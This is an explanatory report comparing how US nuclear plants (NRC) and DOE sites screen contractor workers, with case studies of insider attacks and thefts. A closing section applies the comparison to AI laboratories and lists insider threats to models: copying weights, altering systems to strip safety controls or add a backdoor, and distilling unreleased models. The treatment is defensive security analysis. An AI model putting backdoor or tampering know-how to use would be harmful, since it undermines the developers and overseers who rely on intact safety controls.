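Section 73.55, the rule on physical security at reactors, requires licensees to combine these controls with cybersecurity and physical protection in an insider mitigation program. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Insider Mitigation Program* (2022) describes one acceptable way to do this. The program must deal with insiders who pass on information or help outside attackers, and also with the "active violent insider", who personally damages equipment or attacks staff.

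### What coworkers must look for

Plants teach workers to observe each other through lectures, videos, reading or a computer course, with a refresher or retest each year. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide, the training should cover signs such as:

- changes in mood, unexplained absences and unusual carelessness;
- questions about security or operations that go well beyond the person's job;
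- presence in an area without a good explanation;
- photographs of cameras, fences or guards;
- threats against the plant or the people in it;
- possible tampering, such as misaligned valves, cut wires or holes drilled in pipes.

Suppose a pipefitter sees the welder filming a guard post. He can tell his supervisor, who must promptly inform the reviewing official. The Code of Federal Regulations then requires the official to reassess her access, though he decides how far to investigate. If he has reason to doubt that she is trustworthy or reliable, he must withdraw or end her access while he investigates, so one report can take her off the job before anything is proved.

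Plants must also run an employee assistance program, which offers confidential counseling. Its staff can tell the plant if someone seems likely to hurt themselves or others. The NRC's guide warns against giving workers the impression that they will lose their access if they ask for help, since they would then hide their problems.

### How well can coworkers judge a stranger?

Many of these signs are changes in behavior, which coworkers can recognize only if they know how the person normally behaves. A permanent employee's colleagues may notice that he has stopped joining them for lunch or has started making mistakes, but people who met the welder two weeks ago can't tell whether she is always this quiet.

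Even someone who has never met the welder can notice other signs, such as that she is drunk, is filming a guard post or has no reason to be in the pump room. But these are harder to spot during an outage, when a thousand or more newcomers are working all over the plant. Unfamiliar faces are normal then, and someone who asks for directions to the wrong building is probably just lost.

Some outage crews travel together, so a foreman may have known the welder for years. He is then much better placed to notice a change in her, but he may hesitate to report it because he is her friend, needs her to finish the job, or knows that a denial at one plant could follow her to others. A coworker with a grudge might report her too readily.

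Sabotage is so rare that almost every report will concern someone who isn't planning any. Reviewing officials therefore have to treat a report as a reason to ask questions. Coworkers have to believe that officials will do this, because people would stop reporting odd remarks if a report usually ended someone's career.

Behavioral observation is probably good at catching drunkenness, threats and open misconduct, even among strangers. It is much less likely to catch a careful person who behaves normally for four weeks. Plants could improve detection by putting each newcomer in a crew with someone who has worked with them before, and by asking that coworker directly about the newcomer.

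### Reporting arrests, and the later rechecks

The welder must promptly report any legal action that could lead to jail, a court order or a court appearance, such as an arrest, an indictment, criminal charges or a conviction. She doesn't have to report minor matters such as parking or speeding tickets. On the day the report arrives, the reviewing official must evaluate it and decide on her access.

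If she reports an arrest on Monday, she may be off the job that evening. If she hides it, she can keep working, but the plant can end her access for the concealment alone if it finds out. The longer the plant would take to find out, the more tempting it is to stay silent.

A worker's criminal history update is due within five years of the last one, and the manual that plants follow doesn't require a new FBI check for someone who returns within a year. A welder who works every spring and fall could therefore work for almost five years without a new FBI check. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide, when the new record arrives, the plant should compare it with what she reported.

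The credit recheck is due on the same schedule, and the licensee must complete both within 30 days of each other so that they cover roughly the same period. Critical jobs, such as reactor operator or network administrator, also require a clinical interview before entry. For people in these jobs, both rechecks are due every three years, and a new psychological assessment is due every five.

Under the NRC's guide, two groups of computer staff count as critical. The first can independently change the settings or security controls of a digital system in a way that could harm safety, security or emergency response. The second has extensive knowledge of the plant's cyber defenses, even without the power to change them. The definition depends on what people can do or know, so it can include a vendor's employee.

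If a recheck is late, the licensee must withdraw the person's access until the recheck is done. Under the guide, someone in a critical job can move to less sensitive work in the meantime.

In the annual supervisory review, a supervisor formally considers whether a worker has changed. If he rarely sees her and has to interview her, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide lets him also ask people who work with her regularly. That would help with transient workers, whose nominal supervisor may be in another state. But a worker hired for one outage will usually have left long before her review is due.

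### Limiting access and checking the equipment

A badge for the protected area doesn't automatically let a welder into every vital area. The licensee must keep a list of who may enter each vital area, limited to people with a continuing need to work there. Under the NRC's guide, a possible future need isn't enough. A manager who directs their work must approve the list, and the licensee must update and re-approve it at least every 31 days.

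Suppose the welder's work in a pump room takes three days. If the manager waits for the monthly review to remove her from the list, she could keep her access for the rest of the outage and return to damage the pump. Removing her on the fourth day would prevent this. The 31-day limit is a reasonable backstop for permanent staff, but it would be safer to end outage workers' access to a vital area when their job there ends.

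The insider mitigation program also includes measures that don't depend on judging anyone's character. Under the guide:

- Guards search people for weapons and explosives before they enter.
- Armed officers patrol important equipment at random times, or the plant uses cameras and tamper sensors that alert the response force quickly.
- Operators check equipment on each shift, especially anything a person could disable on the spot without the control room noticing.

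These measures are particularly useful during an outage because an operator who doesn't know the welder can still see that someone has closed a valve that should be open. But, like an escort, he may miss a deliberately weak weld.

The guide also warned licensees not to keep someone with questionable behavior on site and rely on patrols and searches to stop him. The NRC is preparing a new version, listed in its *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) for the June proposal.

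### What drug and alcohol tests show about contractors

The drug-testing program produces the best public data on how contractors' workers compare with permanent staff. SAMHSA, the federal agency for substance abuse and mental health, has published a presentation with draft figures for 2017:

| Drug and alcohol tests, 2017 | |
|---|---|
| People tested | 148,357 |
| People who tested positive or refused a test | 1,143 |
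| Overall positive rate | 0.77 percent |
| Positive rate in random tests | 0.44 percent |

About two thirds of the 1,143 failed before they entered a plant. The others, about 380 people, were already inside, and plants found most of them through random tests.

In the 2017 data, workers for contractors and vendors tested positive at three to four times the rate of licensees' employees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June proposal gives a ratio of two to three times, but it covers a different period, drawing on about 35 years of annual reports. *Analysis of Human Reliability Program Data*, a paper on testing in the nuclear and transport industries, also finds substantially higher positive rates among contractors' workers in random tests. It finds that overall rates at nuclear plants are similar to those in transport.

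The underlying rates are less alarming than the ratio. If contractors' workers made up at least half of the people tested in 2017, at most about 1.5 percent of them failed. A failed test is also much better evidence that someone may make a dangerous mistake than that they intend sabotage. These figures justify more testing of contractors' workers, but they are weak evidence of which group is more likely to contain a saboteur.

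Some people try to cheat. They may refuse to give a specimen, add a chemical to it or hand over urine that isn't theirs, including synthetic urine. A presentation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2023) gives the number of attempts that plants detected:

| Year | Attempts | Share of drug-testing violations | Share by contractors and vendors | Share found at pre-access tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
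| 2017 | 305 | 31.9% | 97.7% | 67.5% |
| 2018 | 298 | 31.0% | 95.6% | 77.5% |
| 2019 | 307 | 34.5% | 97.4% | 73.3% |
| 2020 | 288 | 34.4% | 96.2% | 74.7% |
| 2021 | 274 | 29.2% | 94.5% | 71.9% |
| 2022 (draft) | 264 | 29.6% | 93.6% | 76.2% |

The number fell by 13 percent over the period, but the share of sites with at least one attempt rose from 64 to 75 percent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now estimates that attempts to cheat make up 25 to 30 percent of violations each year.

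Contractors' workers account for nearly all of these attempts, partly because they take so many pre-access tests. A permanent employee usually takes one when hired, while a transient worker may take several in a year and knows roughly when each is coming. A fair comparison would need the number of attempts per test, which the presentation doesn't give.

The minimum penalty for a first positive drug test is 14 days without access, whereas anyone caught cheating on a test loses access permanently. Several hundred people a year still take the risk, which suggests that many expect not to be caught or don't know the penalty. Some probably aren't caught, so the table can't include them.

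This is the main argument for saliva tests. Workers normally give urine samples in private, so they can substitute someone else's urine. A collector can watch a worker give saliva without invading his privacy. The NRC's proposal to allow saliva for every kind of test would prevent the most common way of cheating, at least at plants that choose to use saliva tests.

A negative drug test can also be the laboratory's mistake. Plants check laboratories' work by sending them disguised samples with known contents. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in April 2022 a laboratory reported one such sample, which contained an opioid, as negative because a clerk had entered the wrong testing code. The June proposal would keep these blind samples but end licensees' annual audits of the laboratories, which government experts already inspect twice a year.

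### Why random testing would fall for employees only

The June proposal would cut the annual random testing rate from 50 to 25 percent for most licensee employees. Pillsbury notes that the rate would stay at 50 percent for contractors and vendors, and for employees in critical roles, including licensed operators, certain security staff, people who run the testing program, and supervisors of important safety or security work.

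The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) argues that employees rarely test positive and very rarely cheat, so each test finds fewer violations and plants can safely test them less often. An earlier NRC proposal would also have let plants test employees less often, while keeping the rate for contractors and vendors at 100 percent. The rate for contractors has since fallen to 50 percent.

The weakness in the argument is that employees may test positive so rarely because they expect to be tested. If so, testing them half as often could lead more of them to use drugs. The NRC's explanation of the change relies on past results under higher testing rates and doesn't estimate this effect. But plants would still report their results every year, so the agency could see an increase and reverse the cut.

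For contractors, even a 50 percent annual rate of random testing gives limited protection during a single outage. If 1,500 outside workers each spent four weeks at a plant, they would take about 58 random tests. At the industry's average positive rate for random tests in 2017, those tests would catch one person about every four outages. The true figure is probably somewhat higher because contractors' workers test positive more often. Random tests are therefore more useful for deterrence than for detection, and most of the screening happens in the test before entry.

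### Rap Back, credit checks and supervisory reviews

The FBI's Rap Back service could greatly shorten the time it takes a plant to learn of an arrest. An organization submits a person's fingerprints and subscribes to notices about her. If police later arrest and fingerprint her, the service matches the prints and automatically notifies the organization. The plant would not have to wait for the next periodic check or rely on her to report the arrest.

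Under the June proposal, licensees that joined Rap Back or a similar government program through an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could repeat criminal history checks less often. This seems a good exchange, because a notice soon after an arrest is more useful than a complete record several years later, and workers have less reason to hide an arrest if they expect the plant to find out anyway.

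The service can't warn a plant about someone who has never been arrested, and it is unlikely to pick up an arrest abroad. An arrest isn't proof of guilt, so the reviewing official would still need to find out what happened. Plants should also keep some periodic checks in case a notice gets lost.

For transient workers, coverage depends on when the subscription ends. If a plant cancels it when the welder leaves in May, the plant won't be notified of an arrest in July. The next plant could also miss the arrest if she returns within a year and doesn't disclose it. Continuous coverage would close this gap but would also mean monitoring someone who may not currently work at a nuclear plant. The NRC doesn't settle this question in its explanation of the proposal.

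The proposal would also let licensees in such a program re-approve their vital-area lists less often. This is harder to justify, because the lists are supposed to show who still needs to enter each area for work, and arrest notices don't show whether a worker has finished the job there.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would drop the periodic credit recheck for everyone, whether or not their plant joins Rap Back, but keep the credit check for people seeking access for the first time. It says experience shows that the rechecks add little, and that criminal history updates and coworkers are better at revealing problems.

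That may be true of most problems, but coworkers can easily miss debt, and it doesn't appear in a criminal record. Someone in serious financial trouble may be easier to bribe, particularly for information such as a guard schedule. But many honest people have debts, and a check every five years can easily miss a crisis that begins and ends in between. The NRC gives no figures on how often rechecks have led plants to withdraw access, which would be the best evidence either way. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the recheck for people in critical jobs.

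The third change would no longer require an annual supervisory review for workers whose supervisors see them often enough to form a sound opinion. This would focus the effort on people like a vendor's traveling engineers, whose supervisors see them less. But supervisors who see a worker daily can miss a gradual change, and they would lose the one occasion each year when they have to assess that worker deliberately.

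### Rodney Wilkinson at Koeberg

Rodney Wilkinson worked for a contractor at Koeberg, a nuclear power station that South Africa was building near Cape Town. He took plans of the plant and gave them to the African National Congress, which was then fighting the apartheid government. The organization asked him to carry out an attack, and he went back to work at the site. In December 1982 he smuggled in four limpet mines, set their timers and left the country. The mines badly damaged the plant and delayed its opening. They killed nobody, and they released no radiation because the reactors had not started up.

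There is little doubt that Wilkinson carried out the attack. He described it to the South African newspaper *Mail & Guardian* in 1995, and the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission later granted him amnesty. The finer details come largely from him and his associates.

A thorough search at the gate had the best chance of stopping him, because he had to bring explosives through it. Tighter control of documents might have exposed him earlier, when he took the plans. Patrols might have found the mines before they went off. Coworkers could have noticed him in places where he had no work, though that is harder to spot on a construction site, where people move around constantly.

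A drug test or a credit check would not have revealed his plans, and a new criminal check would have helped only if police had already caught him. A psychological test looks for signs of disturbance, but his motive was political.

Koeberg is also relevant to the NRC's proposal to let new plants delay their full access program until they are about to load fuel. Wilkinson attacked the plant during this period, and although a reactor accident wasn't possible, the damage was severe. A company building a reactor has good financial reasons to screen and search workers before the NRC's rules would require it.

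### Sharif Mobley at US plants

Sharif Mobley, an American from New Jersey, worked as a laborer for contractors at several plants in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Maryland between 2002 and 2008. He then moved to Yemen, where security forces detained him in early 2010 as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. Yemeni authorities accused him of killing a guard while trying to escape from a hospital. His lawyers denied that he was a terrorist.

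His work at the plants is well established, but the link to al-Qaeda remains an allegation. Nobody has publicly shown that he damaged a plant, planned to attack one or passed on information about one. He may have been no threat while he had access, so we can't be sure that the screening system failed.

Behavioral observation had the best chance of raising a concern. According to press accounts of the NRC inspector general's review, coworkers heard him talk about holy war and call non-Muslims infidels, but apparently did not report it. That would explain why the inspector general wanted the training to cover signs of possible terrorist intent. A report might have led an official to question him, though offensive or extreme opinions alone are weak evidence of a plan to attack a plant.

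There was less for the other controls to detect. He passed the background checks, and a drug test can't detect extremism. Checking him against terrorist watchlists would have worked only if the authorities had already listed him. Rap Back would not have helped, because he was arrested in Yemen after he had stopped working at the plants.

### Ilyass Boughalab at Doel

Belgian news organizations reported in 2014 that Ilyass Boughalab, a technician for a contractor, had worked at the Doel nuclear plant near Antwerp for about three years. He had passed a security check in 2009 and could enter sensitive parts of the plant. In late 2012 he left to fight in Syria, where he reportedly died. He was a defendant in the Belgian trial of Sharia4Belgium, an extremist group that sent fighters to Syria.

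Boughalab's access and his departure for Syria are much better established than any danger he posed to the plant. In August 2014, someone deliberately drained the lubricating oil from a turbine at Doel, causing great damage, and the authorities have not publicly identified the culprit. Boughalab had left almost two years earlier, so he can't have done it himself, and no public evidence links him to it.

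The 2009 check may have been accurate when Belgium carried it out, since he could have turned to extremism afterward. Under the US schedule, his next criminal check would have been due in 2014, long after he had gone, and not until 2012 even under the three-year schedule for critical jobs. Neither check would have found much unless he had a criminal record by then.

Coworkers who saw him over three years had a much better chance of noticing a change than people who meet a welder during one outage. A warning from the police or intelligence services could have been even more useful, if they knew of his ties to Sharia4Belgium while he had access. A plant can't investigate its workers' political associations the way a security service can, so it depends on the government to pass on that information quickly.

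## How the Department of Energy clears contractor employees

At the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, unlike at commercial plants, the government itself investigates contractor employees and decides whether to clear them. Their employer can hire them but can't grant them access to classified information or weapons material.

The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the nuclear weapons laboratories and production plants, but contractors operate nearly all of them. In recent years, roughly 95,000 contractor employees and about 14,000 federal employees have worked for DOE. Tens of thousands of the contractor employees need a personnel clearance.

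Most of the rules are in two documents. The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022), an order last changed in October 2024, covers requests, decisions and monitoring. Part 710 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers disputed cases, and its latest revision (Department of Energy, 2024) was its first substantive update since 2016.

The department's orders bind contractors through their contracts. For example, the contract for Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, lists the personnel order among the directives its contractor must follow. On August 18, 2026, the Department of Energy added a new security order, *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), to that list, 13 days after approving it. The new order replaces eight older ones and gives sites more freedom to match protection to risk, but it leaves the personnel order in force. It also bars federal officials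 from delegating to contractors the decision to accept a security risk.

### Q and L access authorizations

DOE has its own two levels of clearance, Q and L access authorizations, because the Atomic Energy Act creates a separate class of secrets called Restricted Data. This is information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing special nuclear material, or using that material to generate energy. Special nuclear material means plutonium and certain forms of enriched uranium. DOE sorts it into categories, and Category I needs the most protection.

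| | Q | L |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Up to Top Secret | Confidential only |
| Special nuclear material | Category I, or smaller amounts that someone could credibly combine to reach it | Normally Categories II and III |
| Other national security information | Up to Top Secret | Up to Secret |

A clearance makes a worker eligible for access, but she must also need the particular information or material for her job. A machinist with a Q clearance, for example, may not read a weapon design unless her work requires it.

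### The job, the company and the employer's check

Suppose the welder from the earlier examples takes a job with a subcontractor at a Department of Energy site that stores weapons-grade uranium. Under the department's order, a contractor may request a clearance only if the worker needs it for tasks in the contract. The request must describe her duties and the information or material she will use. A general statement that the job requires a clearance isn't enough. The main contractor reviews and submits requests for its subcontractors' employees.

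Contractors may not build up a pool of cleared workers or request clearances for classified work they only expect to win. In the commercial system, by contrast, a contractor with a licensee-approved program can keep a worker's authorization current between jobs. DOE's approach limits the number of people with access and avoids unnecessary investigations, but it also makes it harder for a subcontractor to supply a replacement quickly.

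The subcontractor must itself qualify for a facility clearance, a decision that the company is eligible to do classified work. One condition is a review of foreign ownership, control or influence.

The employer then checks the welder before selecting her for the position. Under the Department of Energy's *Security requirements* (2024), a standard contract clause, it must:

- verify her education;
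- contact the employers she lists for the past three years and her personal references;
- check local police records, if the law allows it and she lives in the contractor's jurisdiction;
- run a credit check;
- test her for illegal drugs.

This check looks similar to the ones for a commercial plant, but the employer uses it to decide whether to hire her. In 2009, the Department of Energy stopped requiring contractors to judge whether an applicant was suitable for a clearance, and the employer now evaluates her under its own policies. It must keep a record of the check and, if the local DOE security office asks, provide certain details, including the dates and whom it contacted.

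The employer can skip this review if the worker already holds a federal clearance, or if DOE can reapprove an old one without a new federal investigation.

An employer can hire someone for a sensitive position before the clearance arrives if the local DOE security office approves. Until the clearance arrives, the new employee can't use classified information or special nuclear material that requires one, so the company may pay a skilled worker for months to do other jobs.

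### The federal investigation and decision

The welder fills in Standard Form 86, the government's questionnaire for national security positions, and provides fingerprints. She must be a US citizen and at least 18. Her drug test can be no more than 90 days old when she signs the form. Designated employees at her company may check the form for completeness, but the company must let her fill it in privately and can't use what she writes for other purposes. A federal employee must approve the form before it goes to the investigators.

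The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, handles most investigations. The FBI investigates people who need access to Special Access Programs, which have extra restrictions, and some people in other highly sensitive positions. Investigators examine records and interview people who know the applicant. The same national standards apply to contractor and government employees.

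The investigators send their report to a DOE personnel security office, which must return it if it doesn't meet the investigation standards. DOE classes the final decision to grant or continue a clearance as an "inherently governmental function". Contractor staff can help prepare the case, but only a trained federal employee may make that decision. The worker's employer doesn't normally see the file.

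The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2016) requires a "comprehensive, common-sense judgment" about whether access is clearly consistent with the national interest. Officials apply government-wide guidelines covering matters such as foreign influence, debts, drug use and crime. They consider how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened and whether the person has changed. They must grant access if they find nothing unfavorable. If they still have doubts after weighing a problem, they must resolve them in favor of national security.

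If the investigators find a large unpaid debt, the office can send the welder written questions, interview her or ask for a financial statement. If she shows that the debt came from a hospital bill and that she is paying it off, the office may approve her. If the office suspects foreign connections or unexplained wealth, it can consult counterintelligence staff.

The Bond Amendment, a federal law, is less flexible and, unlike Section 73.56, lists specific grounds for disqualification. It disqualifies people from Q and L authorizations if a US court sent them to prison and they served at least a year, if the military dishonorably discharged or dismissed them, or if an authority found them mentally incompetent. DOE can waive these bars in deserving cases. A separate prohibition covers current unlawful drug users and addicts.

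### A hearing before someone outside the security office

If DOE can't resolve its concerns, it must send the welder a letter explaining them in as much detail as national security allows. She has 20 days to ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, an attorney from DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals. If she doesn't, a senior federal manager decides from the existing record.

At the hearing, the employee can bring a lawyer at her own expense, call witnesses, ask for subpoenas and usually cross-examine people who testify against her. The Code of Federal Regulations allows exceptions for some confidential informants and classified records. In those cases, she should receive a summary as full as security permits, and the judge must consider any disadvantage the secrecy causes her. The judge may not consider how badly the project needs her, even if the work would stop without her.

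Either side can appeal. The three members of the Appeal Panel all work at DOE headquarters, and only one comes from the security field. The panel reviews the existing record, and its decision is final. Someone who loses can ask DOE to reconsider after a year, but needs either new evidence or convincing proof of reform, as well as a genuine offer of a job that requires a clearance.

DOE's review gives a worker much more than the internal management review at a commercial plant does, and it comes close to the government review that Judge Posner wanted for nuclear plant workers. But it isn't independent of DOE, because the judge and panel members all work for the department. Unions can't bargain for an outside arbitrator either, because DOE's order excludes personnel security from collective bargaining.

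The process is also slow. If the welder and the officials use all the time available, about seven months can pass between the letter and a final decision, not counting the time to prepare a transcript. Under Part 710, these times are only targets, and a missed target gives her no legal rights.

Temporary workers have a further problem, because DOE generally ends a case without a final decision if the worker no longer needs a clearance. The welder's subcontractor could finish its work, or give her job to someone else, before she gets a hearing. She would then have no denial on her record, but she wouldn't have cleared her name either, and DOE must note any unresolved concerns in its databases.

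If a problem arises after a contractor employee has a clearance, the manager has two working days to act on a recommendation to suspend it. If the manager suspends it, DOE must tell her employer and any other agency known to have granted her access. She can't use classified material while the case continues, though her employer may give her other work. If she believes DOE is punishing her for whistleblowing, she can complain to the department's inspector general, but the complaint doesn't pause the clearance case.

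### When the job ends

A worker loses her clearance when she leaves or no longer needs it, even if nobody doubts her trustworthiness. The contractor has three working days to notify DOE, and the security office has three more from receiving the notice to withdraw the clearance. That is slow for a high-risk site, so the contractor should end her access on her last day without waiting for the clearance to be withdrawn.

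If a contractor will bring a worker back within 90 days to a job that needs a clearance, it can ask the Department of Energy (DOE) to let her keep her clearance in the meantime. Otherwise she loses it, but under DOE's order she can regain it through a shorter process if she has been without it for less than 24 months and lost it only for administrative reasons. She completes a new questionnaire and provides a recent negative drug test, and DOE checks national databases. If her last investigation is more than seven years old, she must go through the full application again.

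DOE therefore accepts a longer gap than commercial plants do. It can rely on an old investigation for almost two years if nothing unfavorable has appeared, while plants repeat most checks after one year.

### The Human Reliability Program

Some jobs are too dangerous for a Q alone. The Human Reliability Program, under 10 CFR Part 712, adds medical, psychological and supervisory reviews for people who:

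- have access to Category I special nuclear material, or transport or protect it;
- work with nuclear explosives or certain weapon components, or transport or protect them;
- know about weaknesses in the systems that protect these items in transit;
- hold another position that DOE has added because the person could do severe damage.

The program covers both contractor and federal employees. A welder who works unsupervised in a Category I storage area would probably need a Q clearance and certification under the program, while one who repairs pipes elsewhere on the site might need only an L clearance.

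Every year, each participant must pass a supervisory review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a DOE personnel security review. The medical assessment includes an interview with a psychologist, with written psychological tests at entry and every three years afterward. Participants must also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months. Commercial plants require a new psychological assessment only every five years, even for critical jobs.

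A supervisor who has good reason to think someone is unreliable must immediately remove them from these duties. For example, if a supervisor notices that a technician who assembles weapon components has become confused after starting a new medicine, the technician must stop that work at once and receive written reasons within 24 hours. The removal is a precaution, not a finding of guilt, and is not in itself a reason to cut the technician's pay. A doctor might solve the problem by changing the medicine. If the concern is about security, DOE can also review the technician's clearance.

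Keeping removal separate from punishment is one of the program's best features. Workers are more willing to report a health problem, and supervisors are more willing to act on small signs, if a few days away from sensitive work won't ruin a career. But the employer needs other work to offer, and a small subcontractor may not have any. Workers can also lose certification permanently, though they can ask for a review and may keep their clearance.

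### Moving between agencies, and continuous vetting

A clearance from one DOE office is valid throughout the department. If the welder moves to another site and needs the same level of access, the new site confirms her clearance in DOE's database and checks that she needs access there. The commercial industry also has a database, PADS, but each licensee still has to make its own decision about access.

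Federal agencies must also generally accept each other's investigations and clearance decisions, an arrangement called reciprocity. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance from the Defense Department doesn't automatically have a Q clearance, but the Department of Energy can grant one without repeating an adequate investigation. The department's order requires it to decide within five working days of receiving the case. It may refuse if there is new adverse information, if the earlier clearance was temporary, or if another agency has suspended that clearance.

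The five days exclude any time DOE spends obtaining old records or doing additional checks, so an office can meet the deadline even if the engineer waits for weeks. She still needs a recent drug test.

Trusted Workforce 2.0 is the government's effort to replace periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting. While someone holds a clearance, automated checks search government and commercial databases for signs of trouble, such as an arrest or serious debt. DOE staff then confirm that the information is accurate and concerns the right person. They may not take action against someone based solely on an unverified match.

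The Department of Energy's order still requires clearance holders to complete a new questionnaire every five years until the department has fully adopted the new system. They must also report certain events themselves, normally in writing within three working days, and report security concerns about other clearance holders. Those reports matter because a database may reveal a bankruptcy but won't show that someone has started asking colleagues for documents he doesn't need.

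Continuous vetting covers more than the FBI's Rap Back arrest notices, but it has the same gap for people who move between jobs. DOE must stop checking a worker when she leaves, so when she returns it depends on a new questionnaire and database checks to learn what happened while she was away.

### Escorts, restricted areas and temporary clearances

Not everyone at a DOE site needs a clearance. A roofer without one can work on an office building outside the security areas, or enter a controlled area with a cleared escort. The site can also move or cover classified items while he is there. DOE's order prohibits contractors from requesting clearances just to avoid providing barriers or escorts. But a federal site manager can require a clearance if the job makes it too hard to keep the worker from accidentally seeing classified information.

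The Department of Energy can grant an interim clearance for urgent work while an investigation is under way. The requesting office must show that waiting would seriously delay an essential project and that no qualified person with the right clearance is available. Someone who already holds a clearance can get access to a higher level for up to 180 days. Experts can receive one-time access for up to a year.

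Foreign citizens can't hold a Q or L clearance. In rare cases, DOE can give a foreign citizen limited access to certain classified information if the person has unusual skills and no qualified U.S. citizen is available. This access can't include special nuclear material or Restricted Data. Commercial plants, by contrast, can give a foreign citizen the same unescorted access as an American.

These arrangements work better for a brief repair than for a long project with many uncleared workers. Temporary clearances also carry some of the same risk as the temporary access that commercial plants once allowed. DOE limits that risk by treating these clearances as exceptions for particular people.

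### Long waits for new clearances

New clearances can take much longer than a refueling outage. In late 2024 and early 2025, initial Top Secret cases for defense contractors took about eight months on average, even excluding the slowest tenth. A Q clearance requires the same level of investigation, so this is a rough guide to the wait at DOE, which makes its own decisions and may be faster or slower.

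In February 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, kept the government-wide clearance process on its High-Risk List, where it had been since 2018. One major concern was the long-delayed computer system that the vetting reforms depend on. Because the problems extend across the government, DOE can't fix them alone.

### USIS and the unreviewed investigations

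The federal government controls the clearance process, but private companies do some of the fact-finding. USIS was once the largest supplier of background investigations to the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most of the government's investigations, including many for DOE. The company was supposed to review each report for quality before submitting it.

The Justice Department alleged in a 2014 complaint that USIS submitted at least 665,000 investigations, about 40 percent of its total, without completing the quality review between March 2008 and September 2012. It alleged that managers released unfinished cases to meet revenue targets, which employees called "dumping" or "flushing". Blake Percival, a USIS manager, started the case as a whistleblower in 2011.

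In 2015 the company's parent agreed to give up at least $30 million that it claimed the government owed it. The settlement didn't determine liability. Many of the 665,000 reports may have been sound despite the missing review, so the figure isn't a count of people who were wrongly cleared. But federal officials relied on files that the company had wrongly presented as complete to make their decisions.

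Commercial plants face the same danger with screening companies, and leaving the final decision to a federal official doesn't remove it. Percival's part in the case suggests that insiders can expose problems that routine oversight misses, so staff at investigation companies need a safe way to report cheating.

### Roy Oakley at Oak Ridge

Roy Oakley worked as a laborer for Bechtel Jacobs, a DOE contractor cleaning up a former uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. He took pieces of classified enrichment hardware and tried to sell them to the French government. In January 2007 he met an undercover FBI agent who posed as a French agent and offered him $200,000. Oakley pleaded guilty in 2009 to unlawfully disclosing Restricted Data and was sentenced to six years in prison.

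The hardware didn't reach a foreign government, but he had already taken it off the site. It was apparently his attempt to sell it that exposed him, not a background check or a coworker's report. If he had discreetly found a real buyer, the theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

A better investigation might not have helped, since investigators can't reliably predict whether someone will later see a chance to make money. Exit searches and careful records of every classified part had a better chance of stopping him. They matter especially during demolition, when laborers handle large amounts of scrap and a missing piece is easy to overlook.

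### The two models compared

The DOE model gives workers a better appeals process and draws on information that a private company can't get, but the NRC model is better suited to staffing a short outage.

| | NRC model | DOE model |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | Licensees, contractors and screening companies, with an FBI records check | Federal agencies and their contractors, after the employer's own check |
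| Who decides | The licensee's reviewing official | A trained DOE employee |
| Cost | Licensees and contractors pay for most checks | The government normally pays for the investigation, and the employer runs its own check |
| Speed | Suited to outages, with shorter checks for recent workers | Often months for a new clearance, but as little as five working days when another agency has already cleared the worker |
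| Portability | Other plants can reuse checks, but each makes its own decision | Valid throughout DOE, and other agencies must generally accept it |
| Appeal | Review by the licensee's managers, with arbitration under some union contracts | Hearing before a DOE administrative judge, then a DOE appeal panel |

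## Which partner and vendor staff can reach AI laboratories' models, and how they are screened now

The companies that build the most capable AI models also depend on outsiders, but they have no equivalent of section 73.56 or the Department of Energy's clearance rules. Each laboratory decides what to require of its cloud providers, data suppliers and testers, and many of these requirements may be in contracts that the public can't read. The right amount of screening depends on what a person can do, so an investigation that makes sense for an engineer who can copy a model would be excessive for someone who only grades its answers.

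### Copying, altering and using a model

An outsider could harm an AI laboratory, or the public, in three main ways:

- **Copying the weights.** Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever copies them has the model. RAND, a US research organization, calls them an AI company's "crown jewels" in its 2024 report on protecting them. The laboratory still has the original after a theft, so it may not notice, and it can't take the copy back.
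- **Altering systems.** Someone who can change the weights, the training data or the servers could remove a model's safety controls. They could also add a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when someone triggers it.
- **Using an unreleased model.** A person who can only send a model questions can still get help from a system that the laboratory considers too dangerous to release. They could also collect thousands of answers and train an imitation on them, a technique known as distillation.

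The NRC's access rule covers remote workers who can take harmful actions electronically, but the most harmful insider at an AI laboratory may be someone who only reads a file.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate the dangers of giving outside evaluators different kinds of access to a model. Their report comes from the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, and Google supported the work. They rate read access to a model's internals as a high risk for theft, and the ability to change them as the most dangerous kind of access overall. The ratings are judgments based on published research, known incidents and discussions with 39 experts, not measurements of how often each kind of harm occurs.

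### What each group can reach

The table shows what each group's work would normally allow. A particular contract could allow more or less.

| Group | Copy weights | Alter systems | Use an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and data-center operators | Possibly, if encryption doesn't shut them out | Yes, the servers and networks | Not normally |
| Chip and server technicians | Possibly, through physical access | Yes, the hardware | Not normally |
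| Staffing-agency engineers | Depends on their accounts | Often, because they write code | Often |
| Data-labeling contractors | No | Indirectly, through training data | Sometimes |
| Outside evaluators and auditors | Only with the deepest access | Only if they can retrain the model | Yes |
| Customers' and resellers' staff who host models | Possibly, if the weights are on their servers | Yes, the systems that run the model | Yes, if they host it before release |

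Cloud operators control the machines that run a model, though they don't need to use the model in their work. Hurel and colleagues rate access to this infrastructure as a medium risk for theft, but a high risk for stolen credentials and for access that continues after it should have ended, because such access is the hardest to detect and revoke.

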